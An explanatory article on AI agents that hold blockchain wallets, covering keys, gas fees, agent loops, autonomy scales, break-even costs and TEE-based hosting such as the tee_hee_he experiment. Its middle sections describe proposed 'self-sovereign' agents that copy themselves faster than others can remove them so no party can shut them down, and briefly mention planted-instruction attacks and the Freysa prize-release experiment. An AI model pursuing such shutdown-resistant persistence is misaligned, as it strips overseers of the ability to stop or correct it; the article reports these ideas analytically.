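# Self-financing AI agents on blockchains: what exists, where they run, what they do and what limits them

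## Blockchains, wallets and AI agents: the background

An on-chain agent is an AI program that controls a blockchain wallet and chooses its own transactions, without a person approving each one. Most combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with an account that holds cryptocurrency. Some earn money, and a few spend part of it on the computers and models they run on. The name is slightly misleading, because the money is on the blockchain but the model nearly always runs elsewhere.

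### Keys, accounts and wallets

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a bulletin board where anyone can read the messages and nobody can take one down. The computers that add new transactions, called validators on Ethereum, follow a shared procedure to agree on the order of transactions, so nobody can spend the same coin twice. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) places most agent activity on Ethereum and the cheaper networks built on top of it.

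An Ethereum account doesn't depend on a bank. It starts as a random number, 64 hexadecimal characters long, called the private key. Software computes a public key from it, and from the public key an address, which works like an account number. The computation can't be reversed, so knowing the address doesn't help anyone find the private key. To make a payment, the holder signs a message with the private key, and every validator can check the signature without seeing the key. *Ethereum accounts*, a page in the Ethereum documentation, states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys." The coins themselves stay on the public record.

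Creating a blockchain account is free and requires no name or identity document, so a program can generate a key and receive money at once. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026), experiments with paying agents began in crypto because in regulated finance software has to get through account opening and identity checks before it can deal with anyone.

The drawback is that anyone who copies a private key can empty the account, whether that is the developer, an employee of the hosting company or a thief, and the network will treat the theft as a valid payment. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls the key a bearer asset, meaning that it works like cash, and contrasts it with the access codes that web services issue, which the service can restrict or cancel. Whoever can use an agent's key therefore controls its money. A wallet is the software that keeps keys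 and produces signatures. Some wallets add conditions, such as a daily spending cap or a rule that three of five key holders must sign.

### Smart contracts, gas and stablecoins

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs exactly as written when someone calls it. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine, an analogy from Nick Szabo, an early writer on the subject. Its sample contract sells cupcakes for one ether each (ether is Ethereum's own currency). The code checks that the buyer has paid enough and that cupcakes remain, then lowers its stock and credits the buyer. If either check fails, no sale happens. Only the account that created the contract can refill it, which shows that code nobody can tamper with may still give its owner special powers.

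A contract has no private key and cannot start a transaction. Money it holds cannot move until someone with a key sends the contract a transaction.

Every validator re-runs every transaction, which makes computation on a blockchain expensive. Gas is the charge for it. *Gas and fees*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, works through a payment of one ether from Jordan to Taylor. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units of gas. The protocol sets a base fee for each unit, 10 gwei in the example (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), and Jordan adds a tip of 2 gwei. The total comes to

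21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether.

The protocol destroys the base fee, and the tip goes to the validator who includes the transaction. The base fee rises when the network is busy, by up to 12.5 percent from one block of transactions to the next. If a transaction runs out of gas halfway, it changes nothing on the record, but its sender still pays for the gas.

If one ether costs $3,000, Jordan's fee is about 76 cents. That is acceptable for moving thousands of dollars but makes buying one cent's worth of data impractical. "Layer 2" networks make each payment much cheaper by processing transactions away from the main chain and settling the results on it.

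Ether is also a poor unit for small prices because its value changes every day. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of a currency, so a seller who asks for a cent receives a cent. Agents most often use USDC, which is pegged to the US dollar. Wu cites an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a group that promotes Bitcoin, asked 36 language models about money across 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53 percent of the time and Bitcoin as a long-term store of value 79 percent of the time. The stablecoin figure is more credible than the Bitcoin figure because it goes against the group's cause, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it would do in a real purchase.

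Bank cards could in principle do the same job, but card networks authorise each purchase separately. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents, that this overhead makes cards a bad fit for frequent small payments. Stablecoins have a different limitation. Ethereum accepts gas only in ether, so an agent that holds only USDC cannot send it without help.

### How an agent works

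A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model plus a program that acts on the text, and the two work in a loop. The program sends the model the goal, the wallet balance, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools. The model outputs a structured request for a tool, such as "look up the price of ether" or "send 2 USDC to this address". The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that it has finished or the program reaches a limit on steps or spending.

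Alqithami credits much of this design to ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions. Earlier prompting techniques got models to reason step by step, but without any contact with the outside world. With ReAct, the model receives the result of each action and can revise its plan. This loop isn't specific to money, and a wallet is one more tool the model can use.

### Why the model stays off the chain

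Smart contracts and agents can both move money with no person present, but they differ in how predictable they are and what information they use. A contract with the same inputs and the same stored data does the same thing every time, on every machine. The model behind an agent may answer the same prompt in different ways, because the software normally picks each word partly at random. A contract can read only transactions and data already on the blockchain, whereas an agent takes in web pages, messages and the claims of strangers.

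A contract fails through a bug that a careful reader of the code could have found in advance. An agent can fail because the model made up a fact, or because it read a web page where somebody had planted an instruction, and code review won't catch either problem. Blockchain transactions can't be undone, so the mistake stands. Gong proposes "bounded autonomy", in which the agent makes the decisions but predictable code, placed as close to the wallet as possible, enforces fixed rules on what it can spend and whom it can pay.

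The model does not run inside a contract, partly because it is too large. An Ethereum contract can take up at most 24 kilobytes, while a small language model with eight billion parameters needs around 16 gigabytes in a common format, more than half a million times as much. Even if the model fitted, every validator would have to repeat the computation, and the sender would pay gas for it.

Nodes must also agree on the result of running a contract. *Oracles*, the Ethereum page on bringing outside data to contracts, explains that if one node runs a contract and gets 3 while another gets 7, the network can no longer agree on its own record. A model that samples its words would cause this kind of disagreement. For the same reason, a contract cannot fetch a web page, which is most of what an agent does. Finally, the record is public, so everyone could read a private key stored in an ordinary contract.

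Internet Computer's *Onchain AI* describes a partial exception, a language model that runs on that blockchain's own nodes, with a shared random seed so that their results match. The only model available is Llama 3.1 8B, a small one that Meta released in 2024. A prompt can hold 10 kibibytes, roughly 1,700 English words, and an answer can hold 1,000 tokens (word fragments). This is enough to sort messages or answer a short question, but far too little for an agent that reads long documents and plans over many steps, so in practice agents rent a stronger model elsewhere.

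### One payment from start to finish

Suppose an agent decides to buy a market report for 2 USDC. The payment passes through these stages:

1. The agent's program, running on a rented server, sends the situation to the model, which usually runs on the machines of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model replies with a request to pay the seller.
2. The program turns the request into a transaction that names the USDC contract, the seller's address, the amount and a maximum fee. It needs current data from the blockchain for this, and typically gets it from a company that runs Ethereum nodes for others.
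3. The wallet checks the payment against any spending rules and signs it. If a wallet company holds the key or a share of it, that company can decline.
4. Somebody submits the transaction and pays the gas. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. The agent can do both jobs itself, in ether. A "paymaster" can cover the gas for it. Or a service called a facilitator can take the agent's signed permission and submit the payment on its behalf, as happens with x402, a protocol for paying for web requests.
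5. A validator puts the transaction into a block, and the other validators re-run it. Until then it often waits in public view, where traders can see it and slip their own orders in front. For a plain payment this is harmless, but for a trade it can be costly.
6. The USDC contract subtracts 2 from the agent's balance and adds 2 to the seller's. Circle, the company that issues USDC, can block an address, in which case the transfer fails.
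7. The program reads the receipt, passes it to the model, and the loop continues.

The blockchain now holds proof that the agent paid, but not that the seller delivered a useful report. Zhang and colleagues count this gap among the main unsolved problems of agent payments.

The validators are the only party on this list that no single company controls. Wu gives the example of an outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025, which took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other crypto platforms within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. An agent hosted on the affected servers would still have had its money but would have been unable to spend it.

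### From autonomous organisations to agents with wallets

The idea of software that runs its own finances is older than today's language models. In the early 2010s, crypto enthusiasts talked about "decentralized autonomous corporations", whose shareholders would collect the profits of a business run by code. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a glossary entry in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, says this term proved too narrow and was replaced by "decentralized autonomous organization", or DAO.

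In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a DAO as "automation at the center, humans at the edges", meaning that code makes the decisions and hires people for the tasks it cannot do. He reserved the term "autonomous agent" for a program that can run without any human knowing it exists. His existing example was the computer virus. He also imagined a cloud computing business that starts on a single rented server and uses its profits to rent more, installing its own software on each. A simple version would use a fixed list of hosting companies. A better one could work out how to rent from any company given a link to its website, and later versions might upgrade their own code or enter new industries. Buterin recognized that the design was vulnerable to dishonest hosts, which could replace the program's copies with ones that cheat.

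In most of the DAOs that people went on to build, humans make the decisions and code carries them out, which is nearly the reverse of Buterin's idea. Allen and colleagues describe these DAOs as communities whose members vote in proportion to the tokens they own. Contracts could hold and move money from the start, but nothing in them could read a hosting company's website and decide whether to rent from it.

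Language models supplied that part gradually. Gong divides the development into three stages. In the first, contracts and trading bots follow fixed rules. In the second, models explain transactions or flag faulty contracts, while a human or a script handles execution. In the third, agents sign transactions and make payments.

Chatbots with money became widely known in 2024, mainly through Truth Terminal, an experiment by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey that received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) treat Truth Terminal as a model case, alongside Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue tokens to fund themselves and can create further agents. Spore.fun runs on ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents with social media accounts and wallets. In much of this early wave, the money came from people speculating on a token, so it is weak evidence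 of demand for the agent's work.

By 2026 attention had moved to general-purpose agents. Zhang and colleagues point to OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own machines, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, as early signs that agents will deal continuously with outside services and each other. An agent that runs for weeks and needs data, computing and help from other agents will eventually have to pay for something. The wallet, which was most of the appeal of the 2024 chatbots, is a practical accessory for these agents.

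### "Semi-wild" agents and "fenced" environments

Blockchain communities often call such agents "sovereign", and Hu and Rong use the word for agents that no single party can override. The term overstates the independence of most agents in operation. Wu notes that most deployments have spending limits and lists of approved actions, and the payment described above required half a dozen companies to cooperate.

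*Toward Web 4.0*, a survey from May 2026, offers a more careful scale of autonomy. Assistive agents only analyse and recommend, semi-autonomous agents carry out transactions "within bounded permissions", and fully autonomous agents plan and act independently. The survey puts self-sustaining agents, which pay for their operations out of on-chain revenue, in one of the emptiest regions of its map.

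The scale puts freedom to decide and freedom from outside control on a single line, but real agents often have a lot of one and little of the other. An agent may run for months without instructions from a person and still depend on a host that can switch it off and a wallet that caps its spending. "Semi-wild" is a working label, not an established term, for an agent that nobody steers step by step but that can act only inside a setting others control. A "fenced" setting is a host, network or service whose operators or rules decide which programs may run, connect or pay.

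## What makes an agent independent, and what makes it self-financing

An agent can be called independent based on any of five things: who holds its keys, who approves its spending, who controls the computers it runs on, who can change its code, and who pays its bills. These vary separately, so an agent can be independent in only one of these respects. Self-financing concerns only who pays the bills. It is also the easiest kind of independence to overstate, because money from sponsors and customers looks the same in a wallet.

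### Five kinds of control

Alqithami found four common ways of holding an agent's keys among systems in use by 2025. The simplest is a single private key that controls the account. A smart account adds a contract that checks each payment against rules. Threshold custody splits the power to sign into shares on several machines, so a thief who breaks into one can't sign anything. The fourth keeps the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's owner. Alqithami sees designers moving from keys stored alongside the agent's program to arrangements that limit the agent's authority and let somebody revoke it. Making the money more secure therefore tends to make the agent less independent.

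Approval of spending is a separate matter, since rules set in advance can replace a person's approval of each payment. Gong lists features an agent's wallet should support, including time limits, restrictions on which assets it can use, emergency revocation, and an amount above which a human must approve. Such rules can block a sensible purchase that the owner didn't foresee.

The owner of the host machine can switch off the agent's program. Most agents also depend on the company that runs their model. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build and study such agents, points out that a banned account or a discontinued model can halt an agent at once. If the agent uses a model that anyone can download, such as Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen, the model company can no longer stop it, but the owner of the machine still can.

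A developer who can change an agent's code can take its money, even without seeing its key. Suppose the key sits in sealed hardware where nobody can read it, but the developer can still update the program that uses it. The developer can then install a version that sends the wallet's balance elsewhere.

The bills differ from the other four because a sponsor can stop the agent without taking any action. Hu and colleagues note that the owners of most agents pay for every call to the model. If an owner's card expires, or the owner loses interest and stops paying, the agent stops.

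### Levels and scales

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an agent that is free in nearly all of these respects. Their "self-sovereign agent" has four properties:

- Operational independence: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with services without a person watching in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can acquire, manage and spend enough money or computing credit to keep going "without a fixed human sponsor".
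- Persistence: it can move or copy itself to other machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

One classification arranges these properties in four levels. At Level 1, a person supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can end the agent by stopping its process or cancelling its passwords. At Level 2, the agent holds and spends its own funds, and it expects to earn at least what it costs to run. It still depends on one host or on an account in somebody's name, so shutting down that host or account disables it, however much money it has. A Level 3 agent can set up new copies of itself faster than others can remove them. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and undo the bad ones.

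Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but they argue that the parts already do and that somebody will put them together soon.

Real projects haven't followed the order of the levels, in which an agent first covers its own costs and then reproduces. Spore.fun's agents already reproduce, which looks like Level 3, but they depend on token sales for money. Qu and colleagues themselves call projects of this kind economically limited because most rely on a single source of income, typically meme coins. Checking a project against the four properties is therefore more useful than ranking it by level.

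Hu and Rong are mainly interested in the host and the code. They ask who can step in when an agent has to stop or change. An autonomous agent, in their terms, works without continuous direction. A sovereign agent is one that no outside party can end alone. An agent on an ordinary cloud server may be highly autonomous without being sovereign at all, while a program that follows rigid rules on a blockchain may be sovereign with hardly any autonomy. Sovereignty comes from what they call infrastructural hardness, the degree to which the underlying systems resist intervention or collapse. Six things contribute to it:

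- how many independent machines run the program, and how widely they are spread;
- whether the agent alone controls its keys and accounts;
- whether changing the rules takes one party's decision or wide agreement;
- whether the agent has resources that don't depend on a single provider;
- whether anyone can modify the code after launch;
- how far earlier choices restrict later changes.

Moving an agent from a cloud server to sealed hardware on a decentralised network can raise its sovereignty without altering its program at all.

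Hu and Rong place Spore.fun near the top of this scale. They place Truth Terminal, the chatbot that received $50,000 in bitcoin, well below it because the social network X could have suspended its account. In Freysa, an experiment in which people tried to talk an agent into releasing a prize pool, the agent was sovereign only over that decision. The ratings are based on each project's design, not on attempts to shut an agent down. The scale counts money only as a resource that helps the agent survive, so Spore.fun's agents get credit for the tokens they hold, whether or not anyone has paid them for work.

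*Toward Web 4.0* places agents on a scale from assistive to fully autonomous. It also classifies them by what an outsider must rely on to believe that they behave correctly, which may be trust in the operator, sealed hardware, a cryptographic proof, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats, or some mixture of these. A third dimension separates agents that use a blockchain from agents that help to run one. Among the 20 projects in the survey, HeyElsa assists a human, Maiga trades within limits, and Billy Bets places sports bets around the clock with no human involved. Only three of the 20 had public code repositories, so outsiders must check most of these labels mainly against the projects' own descriptions. A fully autonomous agent on this scale manages its own funds, but it need not have earned them. Of the three schemes, only the one by Qu and colleagues requires an agent to cover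 its costs before it can move up.

### Why a wallet does not make an agent autonomous

A survey by Allen and colleagues from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group spanning several universities, lists five common misconceptions about AI and crypto. One is that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and survive on its own. Companies that build wallets and payment systems for agents often make this claim.

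The survey by Allen and colleagues distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers use the word for a system that acts on what it perceives and has learned, beyond any rules written in advance. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers use it for a program that outsiders can't tamper with, censor or shut down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. Today's agents have considerable intelligence autonomy but often little execution autonomy.

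A wallet doesn't make an agent's model more capable or its server harder for an administrator to turn off. It lets the agent trade and pay without waiting for a person to approve. Automated payment doesn't require a blockchain, since agents can also use conventional financial systems through software. But Allen and colleagues acknowledge one advantage of blockchains: they can treat a transaction from a program just like one from a human, and they are hard to censor. That helps an agent if somebody wants to block its payments.

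IC3's industry and foundation partners funded the survey, and Ari Juels, one of its two editors, is also chief scientist at the blockchain company Chainlink Labs. The survey's scepticism therefore can't be attributed to a general hostility to crypto.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that agents without financial autonomy stay dependent on human sponsors, and that agents are "genuinely autonomous" when they rent their own computing and hire other agents for specialised tasks. The proposal relies on programmable accounts, which let an agent pay transaction fees in various tokens and have another party submit its transactions.

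The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Allen and colleagues examine what a wallet does, while *The Agent Economy* considers what an agent could do with a wallet that has enough money in it. An agent that covers its costs escapes one means of control, the sponsor's power to stop paying. The host, the model company and anyone who can update the code still have theirs, and an agent that rents its own computing depends on the provider instead of a sponsor. *The Agent Economy* also assumes that the agent has the money, but a programmable account only makes it easier to pay for computing and doesn't bring in customers.

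### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues express the financial threshold for Level 2 as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is the expected value of R, roughly what the agent would take in on average over many such periods. The right-hand side adds up its costs over the same period:

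- C_inf is inference, the cost of running the model, whether the agent buys calls from a company or rents the processors itself.
- C_tool is the cost of outside tools and services, such as a paid data feed.
- C_cloud is the server and storage for the agent's own program.
- C_tx is the fees for blockchain transactions.
- C_retry is waste, mainly model calls and purchases for attempts that failed.

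Whether an agent covers its costs depends on the period measured. An agent that spends $27 a day and receives $810 from its only customer at the end of each 30-day month breaks even over the month. Over any shorter period that excludes payday, it has no income, and it needs $810 at the start of the month to keep running until it is paid.

*ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency tied to the price of computing, tracks the agent's balance directly:

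T(t+1) = T(t) + R(t) − K(t)

T is the treasury, meaning the funds in the agent's own wallet, and K is its operating cost. T has to stay above zero because an agent that can't pay for model calls is in practice offline. But the equation doesn't require R to exceed K. An agent with a large enough balance can survive for years while losing money every day, so only the break-even condition tests whether it earns the funds it spends.

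That condition leaves out some real costs, such as a developer's unpaid work fixing the agent and possible theft from its wallet. It also treats the expected revenue as known, which it rarely is. Qu and colleagues note that the field lacks comprehensive benchmarks that measure revenue and operating cost together, so an agent may finish a job and still lose money on it.

### One day's costs

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said in early 2026 that its M2.5 model costs $1 an hour to run continuously at 100 tokens per second. An agent that runs all day at that rate spends $24. If each sale brings in 5.5 cents, roughly the mean payment over x402, the agent needs about 436 sales a day to cover the model's cost, or one every three minutes and 18 seconds.

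Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax's figure of $1 an hour as an operating cost for agents, but it covers only the model. At 100 tokens per second, the model writes 360,000 tokens an hour, which cost 86 cents at MiniMax's price of $2.40 per million. The remaining 14 cents buys about 450,000 tokens of input at 30 cents per million, so the figure is based on a model that reads only about a quarter more than it writes. Agents read far more than that, because the program sends the model the record of the task again at every step. An agent that takes 120 steps an hour, reading 30,000 tokens and writing 500 each time, would pay $1.08 for input and 14 cents for output. The total of $1.22 is close to MiniMax's figure, but nearly nine tenths of it is for input. Caching, which MiniMax supports, can make rereading the same text cheaper, so a long-running agent's bill depends heavily on how well its program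 uses the cache.

For the other terms, this example assumes that the agent pays $2 a day for data and 50 cents for a small server, that each sale costs a tenth of a cent in blockchain fees, and that a tenth of its model calls produce nothing useful. Those failed calls account for $2.40 of the $24 (C_retry), leaving $21.60 for C_inf. They don't raise the $24 because the agent already runs all day. The total comes to about $27 a day, which takes 491 sales to cover.

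The choice of model changes this more than anything else. At 50 tokens per second, M2.5 costs 30 cents an hour according to MiniMax's model card, which brings the model's share down to $7.20 a day, or 131 sales. MiniMax also puts M2.5's output price at a tenth to a twentieth of the prices for Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 at the time. If the whole model bill scaled in the same way, an agent on one of those models would have spent between $72 and $144 a day and needed about 1,300 to 2,600 sales. These figures don't show whether M2.5 is good enough to make 131 sales a day.

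### Which income should count

Money reaches an agent's wallet in several ways, and only some of them show that it can support itself.

Payment for work is the clearest case of self-financing, because a buyer with no stake in the agent's survival pays for something it produced. Qu and colleagues cite a builder's report on LinkedIn of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about ten cents a post, or about $29 a day, slightly more than the $27 in the example above. They give no costs for this agent, and one good week is a short record for a business that depends on a publishing platform's policies.

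Trading gains should count too, but only net of losses, over a period long enough that one lucky bet doesn't decide the result. They should also exclude what the agent's capital would have earned anyway. If somebody gives an agent $100,000 and it makes 5 percent in a year when a safe deposit pays 4 percent, its trading has brought in only $1,000 of the $5,000 gain.

Money from token sales is capital, not revenue, much like the proceeds when a company issues shares, except that the token buyers may have no claim on the agent's earnings. *Toward Web 4.0* identifies the dominance of speculation as the critical gap in agent economies. A share of the fees on trades in the agent's token is harder to classify because it can arrive every day, like wages. But it depends on people continuing to trade the token, so it should be counted separately from payment for work.

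Donations shouldn't count as self-financing. Hu and Rong make this point about Truth Terminal, whose bitcoin holdings were "received rather than self-generated".

Subsidies are the hardest to spot because they lower costs instead of appearing as income. A hosting company may give the agent free credit, or a facilitator, the service that submits an x402 payment, may cover its gas fees. An accurate calculation adds these costs back at market price. If a sponsor gives the $27 agent free model calls, its recorded costs fall to about $2.55 a day, and 47 sales appear to cover them. Without the sponsor, it would need more than ten times as many sales.

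An agent that pays part of its surplus to its owner is still self-financing, just as a company that pays dividends is still profitable. Qu and colleagues describe such an arrangement, which they call taxation, in which an agent whose balance exceeds a set level passes part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer.

An agent is self-financing if payment for its work and properly adjusted trading gains cover its full costs, including any that are subsidized, over a stated period in which nobody adds funds. Paying its own bills is a weaker condition, because it requires only that the money come from the agent's wallet, whatever its original source.

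### Three hard cases

Zhang and colleagues define an autonomous financial agent as software built on a language model that has ongoing access to money, plans and carries out transactions without needing approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. This excludes bots that follow fixed rules and tools that wait for a human to confirm. A trading bot qualifies if a language model picks the trades, even if it uses its owner's account, because the definition includes delegated access to somebody else's money.

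Suppose such a bot makes $40 a day after losses and costs $27 a day to run. The owner keeps the $40 and pays the $27 with a credit card. The bot is profitable but not self-financing, because it will stop if the owner forgets to renew the card, even while it is making money. If the owner sets up the trading account to pay the server and the model company automatically, the bot becomes self-financing, but it still isn't independent, because the owner can close the account, cancel the server or rewrite the program. This arrangement is stable, and many owners would prefer it.

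A smart contract that collects fees has the opposite profile. An exchange contract might take a small cut of every trade for years, with no owner able to change it. Its users pay the gas whenever they call it, so it costs almost nothing to run and passes the break-even test with its first fee. It also has more execution autonomy than nearly any agent. But it makes no choices, and it can spend the fees only in ways its code provides for. The break-even test is useful only for agents, because a system with no model to run can easily cover its costs.

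An agent living on a gift is the case most likely to cause confusion, because from outside it looks just like one that earns. If it spends $27 a day, a gift of $50,000 lasts about five years. During that time the agent would hold its own keys, pay its own bills and need no one's help, without ever having sold anything. Investing the gift would not make the agent self-financing. About $197,000 invested at 5 percent a year yields $27 a day indefinitely, but that income would support even an agent that did nothing.

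The agent described in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) pays its own blockchain bills but isn't self-financing. A patron used to pay these bills, but the developers then gave the agent its own account. The protocol deducts a survival cost from this account in every cycle, without the agent deciding to pay, and a check on the blockchain rejects the cycle if the balance is too low. The paper compares the deduction to biological metabolism. It describes an agent that also earns the money to cover its costs as "not yet realised".

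### Narrow niches, falling costs and competition

Qu and colleagues concede that operating costs may exceed what most agents can earn in the near term. But they argue that an agent only needs to be profitable at one narrow task, or during intermittent periods of work, and that the range of profitable tasks grows as models get cheaper.

The agent needs as many as 491 sales a day because it pays for a model that runs whether or not anyone is buying. An agent that runs its model only for paid jobs avoids this. At the prices of MiniMax's faster version, a job that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs about 1.1 cents, or 1.2 cents if a tenth of the calls are wasted. A sale at 5.5 cents then leaves 4.2 cents after fees, and 60 sales a day cover the data and the server. However, the agent can't look for customers or notice that a rival has undercut it while it is idle.

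Falling costs are well documented, but estimates of the speed differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the price per token at the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which token prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. How fast an agent's costs fall will therefore depend on the work it does. At tenfold a year, the low end of the range for token prices, the $24 a day from early 2026 would shrink to $2.40 by early 2027.

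An agent's customers and rivals can buy the cheaper models too. Epoch AI treats the fall in token prices as a sign of more competition among model companies. The market for what agents sell is probably easier to enter than the market for models, since a newcomer needs only a rented model, a server and a wallet. Qu and colleagues write that profit opportunities decay, and that agents which can copy themselves cheaply will push down the price of standardised digital work. They are discussing the effect on human freelancers, but the agents would face the same pressure.

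The outcome depends on whether the sale price falls along with the cost of inference. The table gives the daily sales needed to break even, assuming, as in the example, that data and a server together cost $2.50 a day and fees are a tenth of a cent per sale.

| | Early 2026 prices | Inference 10 times cheaper | Inference and sale price both 10 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs all day | 491 | 91 | 1,089 |
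| Agent runs only for paid jobs | 60 | 48 | 758 |

If the sale price stays the same, cheaper inference helps the agent that runs all day a great deal but helps the other only slightly, because most of the other agent's costs are for things besides inference. If the sale price falls as fast as the cost of inference, both agents end up worse off, because servers, data and transaction fees don't get 10 times cheaper in a year and the agents have to pay for them out of sales worth about half a cent each. A real market would probably fall between these two cases.

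Competition alone wouldn't make self-financing impossible. Sellers who can't cover their costs leave, and prices settle near the level at which the most efficient ones break even, which is all that self-financing requires. But an agent with no margin can't build up a reserve, so a bad week would put it out of business. Subsidised rivals are a greater threat. An operator who runs an agent as a hobby, or to promote a token, can keep selling below cost until the money runs out, and an agent that lives on its earnings can't match that price. A niche stays profitable when the agent has something others can't rent, such as its own data or customers who already trust it, and an operator usually has to supply that at the start.

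## Hosts that run only verified code

The owner of an ordinary server can read the memory of every program running on it, including any private key an agent keeps there. The owner can also swap the agent's model for a cheaper one, edit what the agent reads or write posts in its name. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Of the seven agent platforms the paper reviews, four leave the operator in full control of execution, and none makes an agent completely independent of its host.

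Trusted execution environments (TEEs) take these powers away from the owner by running code in a sealed area of the machine. The processor encrypts this area's memory and keeps out other software, even the operating system. Intel's older version, SGX, seals a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP seal an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on part of a real one), so a developer can put an ordinary agent inside with few changes.

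Sealing an agent in a TEE helps a customer only if the customer can tell that the agent is there and which program it is running. The hardware provides this information through attestation, a signed statement about the code it has loaded. An attested-only host checks this statement and gives an agent its keys only if the agent's code passes.

### From published code to a released key

Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, describe an open-source framework for such hosts that they developed at the hosting company Phala Network. On a machine with Intel's TDX, the process goes roughly like this:

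1. The developer publishes the agent's source code, builds it into a package and computes the package's hash, a short fingerprint. Changing a single character in the package produces a completely different hash.
2. When the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one, meaning that it computes its hash. The processor's own module measures the firmware, the firmware measures the virtual machine's settings and the core of the operating system, and so on up to the agent's package. The results go into special registers in the hardware.
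3. The agent's program generates a private key inside the sealed memory and computes the matching public key.
4. The hardware issues a signed statement, called a quote. It contains the measurements, details of the machine's security version and a field that the program fills in itself, for example with its public key. The signature traces back to Intel.
5. An outsider checks the signature, builds the package from the published source and compares the hashes. If they match, the public key in the quote belongs to a program with that code, running in a TEE.
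6. A key service makes the same comparison automatically. If the code is on its approved list, the service releases the program's secrets, such as the key to its encrypted disk. Any other code gets nothing.

Software can add to the last of these registers but can't overwrite it. The processor combines each new measurement m with the register's current value r:

r_new = SHA-384(r_old ‖ m)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The register starts at zero, and its final value depends on every entry and their order. If the log shows a machine loaded an extra program before the agent, nobody can erase that entry.

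Step 6 is needed because a key held only in one machine's memory is lost when the machine fails. Conventional TEEs can save data to disk, but they encrypt it with a secret built into the chip, so no other machine can read it, even one running identical code. The key service in dstack instead derives each application's keys from a single root key and the application's identifier, so a replacement machine running the same approved code gets the same wallet.

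That makes the root key the most valuable secret in the system. Zhou and colleagues developed two ways to store it. In the first, every machine in the key service holds a full copy, so the key survives as long as one machine does, but a break-in at any of them exposes it. In the second, each machine holds only a share of the key, as in threshold custody.

A smart contract keeps the list of approved code. To upgrade an agent, the developers submit the hash of the new version to the contract. Once enough of the approvers named in the contract have signed, the key service starts giving the agent's secrets to machines that run the new version.

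### The tee_hee_he experiment

In October 2024 the chatbot Truth Terminal was popular on the social network X, but its followers couldn't check who had written a given post. Its operators knew the account's password, and a person had to copy the model's text into X by hand. Members of Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a research group that works on Ethereum, built tee_hee_he, an agent meant to let its makers prove that they weren't posting for it. According to the timeline in Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, it went live on 29 October 2024, on an early version of dstack.

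The wallet was the easy part. The program generated a private key inside the TEE and never sent it out, so no person had ever seen it. An X account is harder because somebody has to open it, and that person knows the password. A promise to forget a password is worthless as evidence. The team therefore had the program take the accounts over:

1. The developers gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program confirmed that this account had none, then generated a new password and locked the developers out.
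2. Using a browser inside the TEE, it logged in to X and changed that password too. It replaced the linked email address with the one it now controlled, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions.
3. It obtained a token from X that allowed it to read and post through X's programming interface.
4. Immediately after the password change, the hardware produced a quote containing the account's name. The published program requests this quote only once it has taken over the account, so the quote is evidence that the takeover happened.

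After that the agent posted every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether. Its control was exclusive only in the sense that its developers were shut out. X could still suspend the account, and the email provider could presumably get into the mailbox.

The arrangement was also set to end seven days after launch, when the program would print the account's credentials to a log that the developers could read, so that they could recover the account or pass it to a new agent. Nous Research mentions releasing only these credentials and says that the wallet's key never leaves the TEE. If the program had no way to restore that key on another machine, permanently shutting down the original would have made any ether in the wallet inaccessible. The developers could shut it down at any time, and the agent ran on no other machine.

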